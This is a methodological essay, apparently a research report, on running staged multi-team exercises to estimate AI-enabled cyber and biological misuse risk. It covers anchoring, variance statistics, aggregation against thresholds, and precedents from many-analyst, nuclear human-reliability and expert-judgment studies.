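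The definitions matter as much as the diagram. Suppose one team assumes 2,000 attempts with a 6.4% success rate, while another counts every scan as an attempt and assumes 2 million with a 0.0064% success rate. Both expect 128 successful attacks. If the organisers told both teams to use 2,000 attempts without defining an attempt, the second team might keep its success rate, and the two answers would then differ by a factor of 1,000.

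In phase 4, every team reads the same incident evidence and chooses its own values, which can differ widely. Among SaferAI's sources on how often criminals both encrypt and steal data, three found data theft in 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases. Another found a second form of extortion in 41% of attacks, and another found stolen data in 30% of attacks that involved encryption. Choosing 96% instead of SaferAI's 40% would more than double the estimated number of groups. Some of these sources measure slightly different things, so each team has to decide which one answers the question and should note the passage it relied on.

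In the last phase, teams can still get different results even though they all now have the same model and the same numbers. For example, SaferAI gives the number of groups as most likely 10, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. A team that mistakes 1 and 40 for the minimum and maximum and uses the PERT formula gets a mean of 13.5 groups. A team that treats them as percentiles and fits a PERT distribution starting at zero gets a mean of about 18, which would make its expected harm about a third higher.

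Errors found in phase 5 were probably there from the start and inflated the spread in earlier phases too. Teams should correct their earlier submissions, and the organisers should publish the results with and without the corrections. Otherwise readers could mistake a misread percentile for a disagreement about criminals.

### How should organisers choose and manage the teams?

At least two teams should use each method, as Boring and colleagues advise. In the hydrogen exercise, two partners used a risk matrix, a grid that ranks accidents by likelihood and severity. One put more than 20 scenarios in the red zone, and the other put all of its scenarios in the green. They had scaled the two axes differently, which nobody would have noticed if only one of them had used the matrix.

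Two teams are a bare minimum. Boring and colleagues review a study that assigned ten analysts, screened for experience, to each of three methods for predicting human error. An AI exercise is unlikely to find 30 qualified teams. For small exercises, Boring and colleagues recommend testing fewer methods with more teams on each.

Two methods seem enough for the running case. One would be a chain of attack steps like SaferAI's. The other would start from reported ransomware losses and estimate how much Model X would increase them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* offers another method, but like SaferAI's it uses Bayesian networks, so it may be too similar to be a good second choice.

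Teams with enough time could also try both methods. GexCon, a Norwegian company in the hydrogen exercise, estimated the pressure from an explosion in the compressor building at 0.4 bar with a simple model and 12 bar with a detailed simulation. The partners would have missed this difference if GexCon had used only one model. The type of model may not have caused it, though, because the higher figure also assumed that the building had strong walls.

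All teams submit their answers before discussing them, and they don't see each other's numbers until phase 5 is over. They then meet, discuss the results and submit a final revised estimate, which the organisers report separately. This is stricter than a Delphi study, because teams learn from each other only at the end.

Teams send questions to the organisers, who share the answers with everyone. This is fair, but it can give away ideas during the free phase. If a team asks whether to include attacks through a shared IT supplier, publishing the answer reveals a scenario that some other teams might have missed. The organisers could answer such questions by pointing to the general definitions and publish the exchange only once phase 1 has closed. They would still publish answers to factual questions straight away.

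The reporting form should ask for:

- the scenarios the team considered, including those it rejected and why
- each intermediate quantity, with its unit, period and definition
- a median, a mean, and 5th and 95th percentiles
- the chance that total harm exceeds $1 billion
- the source and exact passage behind each number
- any assumption that the team thinks would change the total by more than a factor of two.

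The hydrogen exercise shows why intermediate quantities are worth collecting. For the leak in the compressor building, the partners' estimates of how fast the gas escaped, how long it took and how much could burn were generally within a factor of two, but their estimates of the explosion pressure ran from 0.2 to 12 bar, a factor of 60. The disagreement therefore arose late in the calculation, and Ham and colleagues think it probably came from assumptions about when the walls would give way. If they had collected only the pressures, they would have known much less about where the estimates diverged.

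The question about $1 billion addresses the chance of a very large loss, which a mean can hide. SaferAI's researchers note that decision-makers may care more about that chance than about the average loss, and that experts find it hard to allow for rare extremes when they estimate an average.

A separate group of experts would estimate total harm directly, with and without Model X. They would see the brief and the whole evidence pack but no risk model. They would answer once, discuss their reasons, and answer again. If their estimates were well above those of every team, the risk models might be leaving something out, such as new criminals attracted by higher profits. The experts could also be overestimating the harm, so the gap would only be a reason for the organisers to look for a cause. Members of the modelling teams should also write down their own direct estimates before they start.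 This takes little time and would show whether building a model changed their minds.

### Do the early phases influence the later ones?

A team that has spent weeks defending a total of $200 million will almost certainly be influenced by it when the organisers hand over a new structure. With nine attack steps, raising each probability by 8%, from 60% to 65% for example, doubles the total, so a team could drift back to its old answer through small, defensible adjustments without noticing. The spread would then barely change in phase 3, and the organisers might wrongly conclude that structure doesn't matter.

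Teams can also move closer together because of social pressure rather than evidence. The common list in phase 2 shows each team what the others thought of, and a team that sees six scenarios it missed may become less confident about the rest of its analysis. These two effects push the spread in opposite directions, so organisers can't correct for them with a simple adjustment.

The organisers should remove all numbers from the scenario list and the structure, and ask teams to enter their parameters before the form calculates a total.

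The best check for anchoring is to add two new teams at phase 4 and give them the brief, the common structure and the whole evidence pack. These teams would have no earlier total to defend. If their estimates were similar to the original teams', anchoring would probably be a small problem. If the new teams agreed with each other but differed clearly from the original teams, the organisers should distrust the changes in spread between the earlier phases. With just two new teams, this check would detect only a large effect.

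### Does the order of the phases change the answer?

The choice of model and data can change the estimate a lot. Suppose one team bases its model on reported losses, uses police records and estimates $60 million, while another models a chain of attack steps, uses insurers' data and estimates $480 million. The table shows the estimate each combination of model and data would give.

| | Police records | Insurers' data |
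|---|---|---|
| Model based on reported losses | $60 million | $90 million |
| Chain of attack steps | $80 million | $480 million |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 8. If the organisers first tell both teams to work from reported losses, the estimates become $60 million and $90 million, and structure seems to have caused most of the disagreement. If they first tell both teams to use police records, the estimates become $60 million and $80 million, and evidence seems to be the main cause. On a log scale, structure explains 80% of the gap in the first order and 14% in the second.

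Both orders are valid. The very high estimate appears only when a team combines the chain with the insurers' data, so the two causes can't be fully separated. One solution is to average over the possible orders, which gives structure 47% and evidence 53%. SaferAI's researchers use the same idea, called Shapley values, to divide uplift among the parameters of their models. The average is a fair summary, but it hides the effect of that particular combination, so organisers should also publish the result for each order.

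The phases can run in only a few orders. Teams can't share a structure until they agree which attack it describes, and they can't share parameter values until they have a structure. The organisers can choose only when to fix the evidence, which could be before the scenarios, between the scenarios and the structure, or after the structure, as in the five phases above.

Once the teams share a structure, the organisers can also test some combinations themselves. If every team submits its spreadsheet or code, the organisers can put one team's number of attackers into another team's calculation and see how the total changes. This takes no further work from the teams and can't anchor their estimates. It doesn't work for the free phase because the teams' models may contain different events, as they did in the ASSURANCE exercise.

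### How many teams would it take?

The cleanest way to avoid anchoring and order effects is to have each team do a single analysis and to vary what the organisers fix for each team. The organisers can supply the scenarios, structure and evidence or leave any of them to the team, and six combinations of these choices make sense. Each combination in which teams choose their own structure needs four teams, two for each of the two methods. Two teams are enough when the organisers supply the structure.

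| What the organisers fix | Teams |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the brief | 4 |
| Scenarios | 4 |
| Evidence | 4 |
| Scenarios and evidence | 4 |
| Scenarios and structure | 2 |
| Scenarios, structure and evidence | 2 |
| Total | 20 |

Twenty teams is more than any of the earlier exercises had. ASSURANCE had seven, the hydrogen exercise had nine, and the human-factors exercise had fifteen. Another problem with this design is that different teams work under different conditions, so high estimates from a couple of pessimistic teams in one group can look like an effect of whatever the organisers fixed for that group. A staged exercise avoids this by comparing each team with its own earlier answer, since a team that is always pessimistic is pessimistic in every phase.

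A mixed design with ten teams would make better use of limited expertise. Eight teams, four for each method, start with the free phase and then split into two tracks, each with two teams per method. One track follows the five phases in the order described above. The other receives the incident evidence right after the free phase, then the common scenarios, then the common structure. Both tracks end with the common values. The remaining two teams are the newcomers, who join once the scenarios, structure and evidence are fixed in both tracks.

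If fixing the evidence reduces the spread by about the same amount in both tracks, the order probably doesn't matter much. If the reductions are very different, the organisers would report both and avoid naming a single main cause. With four teams in each track, only a large difference would be convincing.

Ten teams leave little room for dropouts. Only six of the nine partners in the hydrogen exercise took part in its second stage, and losing one team in this exercise would leave one method with only one team in one of the tracks. Organisers should try to recruit one or two spare teams for each method. If they can find only four teams, they should keep two methods with two teams each, take every team through the phases in the same order, and state that they haven't tested for anchoring or order effects.

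## What would the spread between teams reveal?

Suppose that in the free phase of an exercise, six teams estimate the chance that criminals with access to an AI model will cause a catastrophic cyberattack within a year. Their answers are 1, 3, 10, 20, 100 and 300 in 100,000. These figures are invented, as are the others in this section without a named source.

The highest estimate is 300 times the lowest. Adding a team can never lower that ratio, so the standard deviation is better for comparing exercises of different sizes. The base-10 logarithms of the six estimates are 0, 0.48, 1, 1.30, 2 and 2.48, and their standard deviation is about 0.93. A typical estimate is therefore about a factor of eight from the group's geometric mean, which is roughly 16 in 100,000.

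### How little do six teams establish?

Six other teams would have produced a different spread. If the logarithms of all possible teams' estimates follow a normal distribution, organisers can calculate how far off their measured standard deviation might be. The formula in *Confidence Intervals*, a textbook chapter, uses two values of the chi-squared distribution, one for each end of the interval. For six teams and a 95% interval, those values are 12.83 and 0.83:

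- lower limit: 0.93 × √(5 ÷ 12.83) = 0.93 × 0.62 ≈ 0.58
- upper limit: 0.93 × √(5 ÷ 0.83) = 0.93 × 2.45 ≈ 2.3

The typical distance from the middle could therefore be anywhere from a factor of 4 to a factor of 190. The table below shows how this interval would narrow if larger groups had produced the same standard deviation of 0.93.

| Teams | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Typical distance from the middle |
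|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 to 3.5 | Factor of 3 to 2,800 |
| 6 | 0.58 to 2.3 | Factor of 4 to 190 |
| 10 | 0.64 to 1.7 | Factor of 4 to 49 |
| 20 | 0.70 to 1.4 | Factor of 5 to 22 |
| 32 | 0.74 to 1.2 | Factor of 6 to 17 |

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008) gives the method for normal distributions, and six answers are too few to check whether the distribution is normal.

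Comparing the spread in two phases is harder still. If different teams took part in each phase, the variance would have to fall by a factor of about seven for a standard test to find the drop statistically significant at the 5% level. The standard deviation would have to fall from 0.93 to 0.35, putting the typical team a factor of two from the middle instead of eight. Using the same teams in both phases makes the test more sensitive only if teams that give high answers in one phase also tend to do so in the next.

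### When does a smaller spread identify a cause?

Organisers can attribute a fall in variance to whatever they have just fixed only if the teams' choices are unrelated. Suppose every team calculates risk as frequency × chance of success × harm, and the variances of the logarithms are 0.40 for frequency, 0.50 for success and 0.30 for harm. If the three were unrelated, the total variance would be 1.20. But teams that assume many attempts may also assume that each is less likely to succeed, perhaps because they count every automated scan as an attempt. The covariance between the logarithms of frequency and success, which measures how far they move together, is then negative. A covariance of −0.25 would reduce the total variance to 0.70, because the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance.

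| What the organisers fix | Variance of the teams' totals (logarithms) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.70 |
| Frequency | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 |
| Chance of success | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Both | 0.30 |

Fixing frequency makes the teams disagree more, because their differences over frequency had been offsetting their differences over success. Fixing the chance of success leaves the spread unchanged, even though they disagree about it most. Fixing both removes more than half the variance, which an organiser who tried only one would miss. Averaging over the possible orders of fixing the inputs assigns 21% of the variance to frequency, 36% to success and 43% to harm.

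Organisers can check for this problem by calculating the covariances from the teams' intermediate results. A strongly negative covariance suggests that teams have defined "attempt" differently, which a shared definition would fix. The calculation also assumes that teams keep their old success rates when the organisers give them a new frequency. A careful team would revise its success rate, so its total might barely change.

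In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) had 146 teams do the same task three times. Using the same government survey, each team estimated how much a US programme that gave work permits to some undocumented immigrants had raised the chance that eligible people worked full time. In the first stage the teams worked freely, in the second they had to use the same definitions of the affected group and the comparison group, and in the third they also received data that the organisers had cleaned.

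| | Free | Common design | Common design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the middle half of estimates (percentage points) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The spread grew in the second stage, and Huntington-Klein and Portner trace this mostly to teams that did not follow the instructions. At most a third applied the common definition exactly, and those that did were more likely to get results like those of the third stage. Even small slips, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the rule said under 16, counted as a mismatch. Organisers of an AI exercise would have to check the teams' spreadsheets before saying that they had held any part of the analysis constant across teams.

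In the third stage, the middle half of the estimates moved closer together, but the standard deviation didn't fall because a few teams remained far from the rest. Even with identical cleaned data, the estimates ran from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 65. The planned tests found no statistically significant fall in the variance of the estimates. The organisers had calculated that 90 researchers would give them an 85% chance of detecting a 15% fall between two stages, and they had many more than 90. An AI exercise with six or ten teams could miss much larger falls, and one extreme team could hide a real narrowing among the others, so it would be sensible to publish every estimate alongside any summary of the spread.

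Cleaning the data for the teams also raised the median estimate from 3.2 to 5.0 points. The spread alone would not show this, so organisers should track the median as well.

Teams' estimates in one stage were only weakly correlated with their estimates in the next (0.20, then 0.08). This is mildly reassuring, because it means teams weren't anchored to their earlier answers. But it is a problem for small exercises, because using the same teams in every stage adds statistical power only if their answers are correlated across stages. Teams that model AI risk may hold firmer views than economists working on an unfamiliar policy, so their answers might be more consistent.

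Asking teams which choices they made and looking for patterns works less well than running the exercise in phases. In the economics study, the choice of statistical method, survey weights and error adjustment together explained 16% of the variation in estimates in the first stage and 2% in the third. Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations*, which compared 18 groups' simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. The case was specified down to the equations, and the groups filled in questionnaires about their software and numerical methods, but most of the variation seemed to come from things the questionnaires did not capture. Nordbotten and colleagues conclude that unreported human choices in setting up, running and reporting the simulations mattered at least as much as the reported computational ones.

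### How much disagreement survives common data?

The best-known test of this question is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018). In it, 29 teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs.

The teams reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a red card for players with very dark and very light skin. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The 29 teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of control variables, which are other factors such as playing position.

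The highest estimate was 3.3 times the lowest. The standard deviation of the estimates' base-10 logarithms, calculated here from the published results, was about 0.11, so a typical team was within a factor of 1.3 of the middle. Two teams, at 2.88 and 2.93, caused much of this spread, and without them the standard deviation drops to about 0.06. The spread was much smaller than the 0.93 of the six invented teams, but it was still enough to divide the teams on whether the effect was significant.

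The teams' uncertainty estimates did not account for their disagreement. One team gave a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.03, another 1.20 to 1.21 and a third 1.70 to 1.72. Another interval was much wider, from 0.11 to 78.66. If teams in an AI exercise reported ranges like the first three, no single value would fit them all, so combining them would require deciding whose method to believe.

Silberzahn and colleagues could not readily explain the spread by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or peer ratings of their work. An organiser therefore can't count on recruiting better teams to remove disagreement. Some of the spread may have come from ambiguity in the question. Three teams controlled for nothing beyond the number of games, so they measured the overall difference in red cards. Most of the others controlled for playing position, which is closer to asking whether referees treat similar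 players differently.

The same issue came up after Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because the data included six measures of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable. Both positions are reasonable. A regulator who receives estimates from several companies is in the situation that Breznau and Rinke describe, and the free phase measures the spread among such estimates. The later phases address Engzell's concern that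 people who seem to disagree may be answering different questions.

Estimates of AI risk would probably vary between teams at least as much as the football estimates did. The football dataset already contained the red cards, so the teams only had to decide how to analyse them. Teams working from past ransomware records would also have to predict the attacks that criminals will make next year with a new AI model, which those records do not contain.

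Hundreds of runs by AI agents would give a precise standard deviation for AI agents, but not for human teams. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), separate runs often reached opposite conclusions even though the AI analysts had the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites evidence that the spread changes with the language model and the persona that researchers assign to it. On the football question, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that 76% of human analyses and 86% of AI analyses answered yes. The AI answers fell into two tight clusters, while the human ones were more evenly spread. AI agents might be more useful for finding ambiguities in a draft brief.

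### Would teams agree more about uplift than about risk?

The football teams estimated a ratio, and ratios can vary less between teams than absolute figures because shared factors cancel. Suppose one team puts the annual risk at 10 in 100,000 without an AI model and 20 with it, and another puts it at 300 and 600. Their risk estimates differ by a factor of 30, but both imply that the AI model doubles the risk. In the ransomware case, a team that assumed higher recovery costs would raise both figures by the same proportion and leave the uplift unchanged.

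If teams' estimates of risk with and without the AI model are equally spread out, teams agree more about uplift than about risk only when the correlation between the logarithms of the two estimates is above 0.5. With the standard deviation of 0.93, the typical distance from the middle is a factor of eight for risk. For uplift, it is a factor of 2.6 if the correlation is 0.9 and a factor of 12 if the correlation is 0.3. Teams in the staged exercise report risk both with and without the model, so organisers could calculate the correlation.

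The cancellation fails when AI adds to the baseline instead of multiplying it. Suppose two teams agree that an AI model will bring in 10 new criminal groups. If one team's baseline is 10 groups and the other's is 21, the first gets an uplift of 2 and the second about 1.5. Cancellation is also impossible for loss of control, which has no baseline without AI.

The available evidence on AI is discouraging. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that experts in the SaferAI ransomware study disagreed widely about the number of attackers and the harm per attack. Every expert received the same baseline, so they were disagreeing about uplift.

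A steady uplift ratio would help a developer compare two AI models, but it can't show whether either is below an absolute limit, because the same ratio can mean different increases in risk. Doubling a risk of 1 in 100,000 adds 1 in 100,000, while doubling a risk of 300 in 100,000 adds 300 in 100,000.

### What happens when the estimates meet a risk threshold?

Suppose a regulator has set a risk threshold of 30 in 100,000 a year, and four of the six teams estimated the AI model's risk to be below it while two estimated it to be above. The regulator could combine the estimates, but the result depends on the method used to combine them.

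| How the regulator combines the six estimates | Result, in 100,000 | Against a threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 15 | Below |
| Geometric mean (average of the logarithms) | 16 | Below |
| Arithmetic mean (ordinary average) | 72 | Above |
| Highest estimate | 300 | Above |

The case for the arithmetic mean is that it follows from treating the teams as equally likely to be right. A one-in-six chance that the risk is 300, a one-in-six chance that it is 100 and so on gives an overall risk of 72. The arithmetic mean also suits thresholds based on expected harm, because expected harm is proportional to probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests regulators could adopt such thresholds. The objection is that one team can decide the result. Without the team that answered 300, the arithmetic mean falls to 27 and the AI model passes.

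The geometric mean treats the estimates as imprecise readings of one value, some too high and some too low. Compared with the arithmetic mean, it is less sensitive to a single very high estimate but more sensitive to a single very low one. If a seventh team answered 0.001 in 100,000, the geometric mean would fall from 16 to 4, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 72 to 62. The geometric mean is also imprecise with so few teams. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 150, from far below the threshold to far above it.

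The arithmetic mean seems the better default for regulating rare disasters, provided that someone has checked the highest estimate for mistakes. The regulator should choose which average to use before it sees the estimates, or people will argue for the one that gives the answer they want.

Companies that choose their own analysts could also exploit the spread. If the teams' answers had a median of 16 and a standard deviation of 0.93, about 39% of teams would put this AI model above the threshold. A company that hired three independent teams and submitted only the lowest estimate would pass about 94% of the time. A regulator could require companies to disclose every estimate they commission, or add a safety margin based on the measured spread. A margin of one standard deviation would divide the limit by about eight, so a single team's estimate would have to be below about 3.6. But six teams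 are too few to set that margin reliably, because the true factor could be anywhere between 4 and 190.

A small spread can still leave the decision unclear. If the teams' estimates ran from 20 to 60 in 100,000, they would differ by only a factor of three but fall on both sides of the threshold. Estimates from 0.01 to 10 in 100,000 would differ by a factor of 1,000, yet all fall below it.

### Which results would call for data, scenarios or methods?

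The table below gives rules for interpreting each phase of the staged ransomware exercise. No source proposes these rules for AI. They follow from the precedents and arithmetic above.

| What the organisers have just fixed | What a sharp fall in spread would call for | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (phase 2) | An agreed list of attacks that every risk estimate must cover | Whether the gap returns when teams add back their own extra scenarios |
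| Structure (phase 3) | Agreed methods, starting with definitions of terms such as "attempt" | Whether teams used the structure as written |
| Evidence (phase 4) | Agreed sources, such as one shared record of incidents | Whether the evidence pack left out sources that pointed the other way |
| Values (phase 5) | Better data if the sources conflict, or agreed rules for reading them if they don't | Which passages the teams relied on |

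The free phase has no earlier result to compare with, so organisers would look at the teams' scenario lists. If the teams with the highest totals got most of their risk from attacks that the others never considered, the obvious first step would be to agree on a common set of scenarios. If the lists were similar but the totals were still far apart, the cause would lie in methods or data.

Phase 5 needs the most care. Every economics team used the same survey from the beginning, but the range of the middle half of their estimates narrowed only when the organisers cleaned the data for them. More data would not have narrowed it, because the teams were turning the same records into different datasets. In the ransomware case, a shared database of incidents would do little to bring the estimates together if one team counted a theft of files without encryption as a ransomware attack and another didn't.

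The teams' own ranges help distinguish the two possibilities. Wide ranges that overlap suggest that the teams lack enough evidence, and better data could narrow the ranges. Narrow ranges that don't overlap, like those of the three football teams, suggest that the teams interpret the evidence differently, and more of the same data would probably make each team more confident in its own answer.

Having teams review each other may not spare a regulator this work. Huntington-Klein and Portner randomly assigned two-thirds of their researchers to blind peer review after each stage, with a chance to revise. Most chose not to revise, and the reviewed teams' estimates varied about as much as those of teams without a review. Researchers were free to ignore the reviews, so a regulator with the power to demand changes might get more out of them.

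If the spread stays wide until phase 5 and then disappears, the teams disagree only about parameter values. The organisers should find out which parameters matter for the decision before anyone pays for better data. Swapping parameter values between the teams' calculations would show which ones push the total across the threshold. In the six-team example, a parameter that moved an estimate from 20 to 40 would change the verdict, but one that moved an estimate from 100 to 300 would not, even though it would account for a lot of the variance.

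## Would agreement between teams mean the estimate is right?

If six teams' estimates fall within a factor of three of each other, the teams are probably either all roughly right or making the same mistake. If their errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.93 as in the invented six-team example, the estimates would be that close by chance less than once in a thousand exercises.

Teams that agree may well share a mistake. In DIGMAP, an assumption that all six teams shared mattered far more than any difference between them. AI teams would probably read the same incident reports, borrow from the same few risk models and hire people with similar training.

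Disagreement is more conclusive because the truth can't be close to estimates that are far from each other. On a log scale, the relationship is exact:

average squared error = (distance from the group's mean to the truth)² + variance between the teams

The spread between teams gives the second term, but the first term depends on the true value, which nobody knows. In the six-team example, at most three of the estimates can be within a factor of three of the true value, whatever it is. A wide spread therefore means that some estimates must be far off, but teams whose estimates are close together could still all be far off.

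Two forecasters with different information could give different probabilities for the same event and both be reasonable. That may excuse some disagreement in the free phase of an exercise, but it is a weaker excuse once every team has the same evidence pack.

### What happened when crews tested the predictions?

Checking whether an estimate is right requires an outcome to compare it with. Nuclear analysts used control-room simulators to get outcomes, which the earlier human-factors exercises lacked. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task, such as isolating a leak. For the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 13 teams predicted how 14 licensed crews would perform in a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway.

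The crews did not know the scenarios, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions. The group assessing the predictions reviewed every team's submission before it saw the crews' results.

In one scenario a tube in a steam generator broke, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews succeeded in the simple version. In a harder version, some of the radiation readings that help locate the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not succeed. Across the study, the predicted failure probabilities varied significantly between methods, although the organisers had defined the events very strictly. Some estimates for the hardest events were far too optimistic. No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so a regulator could not treat any of them as the safe choice.

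The study also revealed a shared mistake. In another scenario, some crews did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. Most teams assumed, as is usual, that one failure makes the next more likely, so they gave pessimistic estimates of whether these crews would still start cooling in time to prevent core damage, but all of those crews did so. Comparing those teams only with each other would have made the assumption look sound.

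With one exception, each method had a single team, so the organisers could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in the United States that corrected this by having two teams use each of four methods. A ninth team used a hybrid. The teams visited the plant and interviewed its staff, then predicted how four of its crews would perform in the training simulator.

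| Scenario in which the event occurred | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and of seal water for the reactor's pumps | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a broken steam generator tube (later event) | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| The same scenario (earlier event) | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Broken steam generator tube, no complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

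Teams using the same method mostly differed by a factor of ten or less, and one of the larger gaps arose because a team had misunderstood the event. Most methods ranked the events correctly, apart from some confusion over the top two. But many teams underestimated the event that all four crews failed, because they either had not studied the scenario closely enough or had drawn the wrong conclusions from the interviews. Every team identified the easiest event, but their probabilities for it varied widely.

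The modest differences between paired teams may make the methods look better than they are. Liao and colleagues point out that some analysts had taken part in the international study and most knew its results, so the analysts may have learned what the organisers were looking for.

Results from four crews can refute a low estimate when failure is actually likely. If a team had estimated a 10% chance of failure in the hardest event, the chance of all four crews failing would be 1 in 10,000. At 50% it would be 1 in 16, so four failures wouldn't be enough to tell whether 50% or 95% was closer to the truth.

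Four successes provide much less evidence. If the true chance of failure were 10%, all four crews would still succeed 66% of the time, and if it were 1 in 10,000 they would almost always succeed. Two teams whose estimates differed by a factor of a thousand could therefore both claim that the crews had confirmed them. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The four crews also came from one plant, so they may have been more alike than crews in general. Liao and colleagues therefore judged the methods mainly on whether analysts had predicted the right difficulties, and treated the numbers as secondary.

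### Testing the estimators instead of the estimate

Organisers can test the people making an estimate even when nobody can observe the quantity being estimated. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known way to do this. Organisers mix the questions they care about with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers they know or soon will. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains the scoring and reviews 45 expert panels that used it.

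For every question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With *N* questions, the test statistic is

2*N* × the sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

where *p* is the expected share of true values in an interval and *s* is the actual share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose that, out of ten true values, one falls in an expert's lowest interval, four in the second, five in the third and none in the highest. The score is 0.68. An overconfident expert whose counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002.

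An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. The product is the expert's weight when the organisers combine the answers, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that only 133 of 516 experts in 49 later studies passed a standard test of calibration at the 5% level. The other three-quarters were off by more than chance would easily explain. To test the weights, Cooke and colleagues set them using 80% of the calibration questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts in 42 of the 49 studies.

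The weighted combinations did better because their ranges were narrower, although their average calibration score was slightly lower than the simple average's (0.43 against 0.54). A regulator worried about rare disasters might prefer the simple average's wider ranges.

Cooke and Goossens also say that an elicitation should not aim for agreement. Experts come to agree through scientific evidence, and a procedure that pushes them to agree sooner only hides their uncertainty.

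An AI exercise could borrow the calibration questions, although neither work proposes this. Teams in the ransomware case might estimate how many victims criminals will name on their leak sites next month, or what share of victims paid, according to a survey that is finished but not yet public. The answers to ten such questions, a common number in Cooke's studies, could show that all six teams were overconfident, which the spread of their estimates can't show. Cooke and Goossens leave open whether doing well on those questions predicts doing well on the others, because people turn to expert judgment when they can't observe the answer.

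A related nuclear exercise tested elicitation procedures for level 2 PSA, which estimates how a damaged reactor's containment might fail and how much radioactive material would escape. Cojazzi and colleagues compared five structured procedures on the same parameter-estimation problem, using measures they had designed for the purpose. The European Commission's *Benchmark Exercise on Expert Judgement Techniques in PSA Level 2* (2001) separately evaluates the answers experts gave without a structured procedure. A second phase was meant to compare methods for developing scenarios, but it only reached a preliminary stage. The exercise therefore offers little guidance on developing scenarios, which is where AI teams would most need help, since they would have to imagine attacks before they could estimate anything.

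### A trial that teams could have predicted

Some parameters in an AI risk model can be measured directly. Several models of biological attacks depend on how much AI helps people with no laboratory training. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether novices could use that ability to do laboratory work.

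In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which 5 people in the internet-only group (6.6%) and 4 in the AI group (5.2%) did.

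Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the result of this trial. The table shows the forecasts and the success rates the trial's planners assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
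| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The groups disagreed about how large the numbers would be, but they all expected AI to help and expected too many people to succeed. Because they all erred in the same direction, averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, had the highest medians, although the groups were too small for firm conclusions about who forecasts best.

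The result is a much better test of the success rates than of the uplift. With 4 successes out of 77, a 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so a forecast of 27% was clearly wrong. But the interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25 implied by the median forecasts. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A team whose risk model assumed that AI doubles novices' chances could keep that assumption, but a team that assumed a fivefold increase would need to explain the discrepancy.

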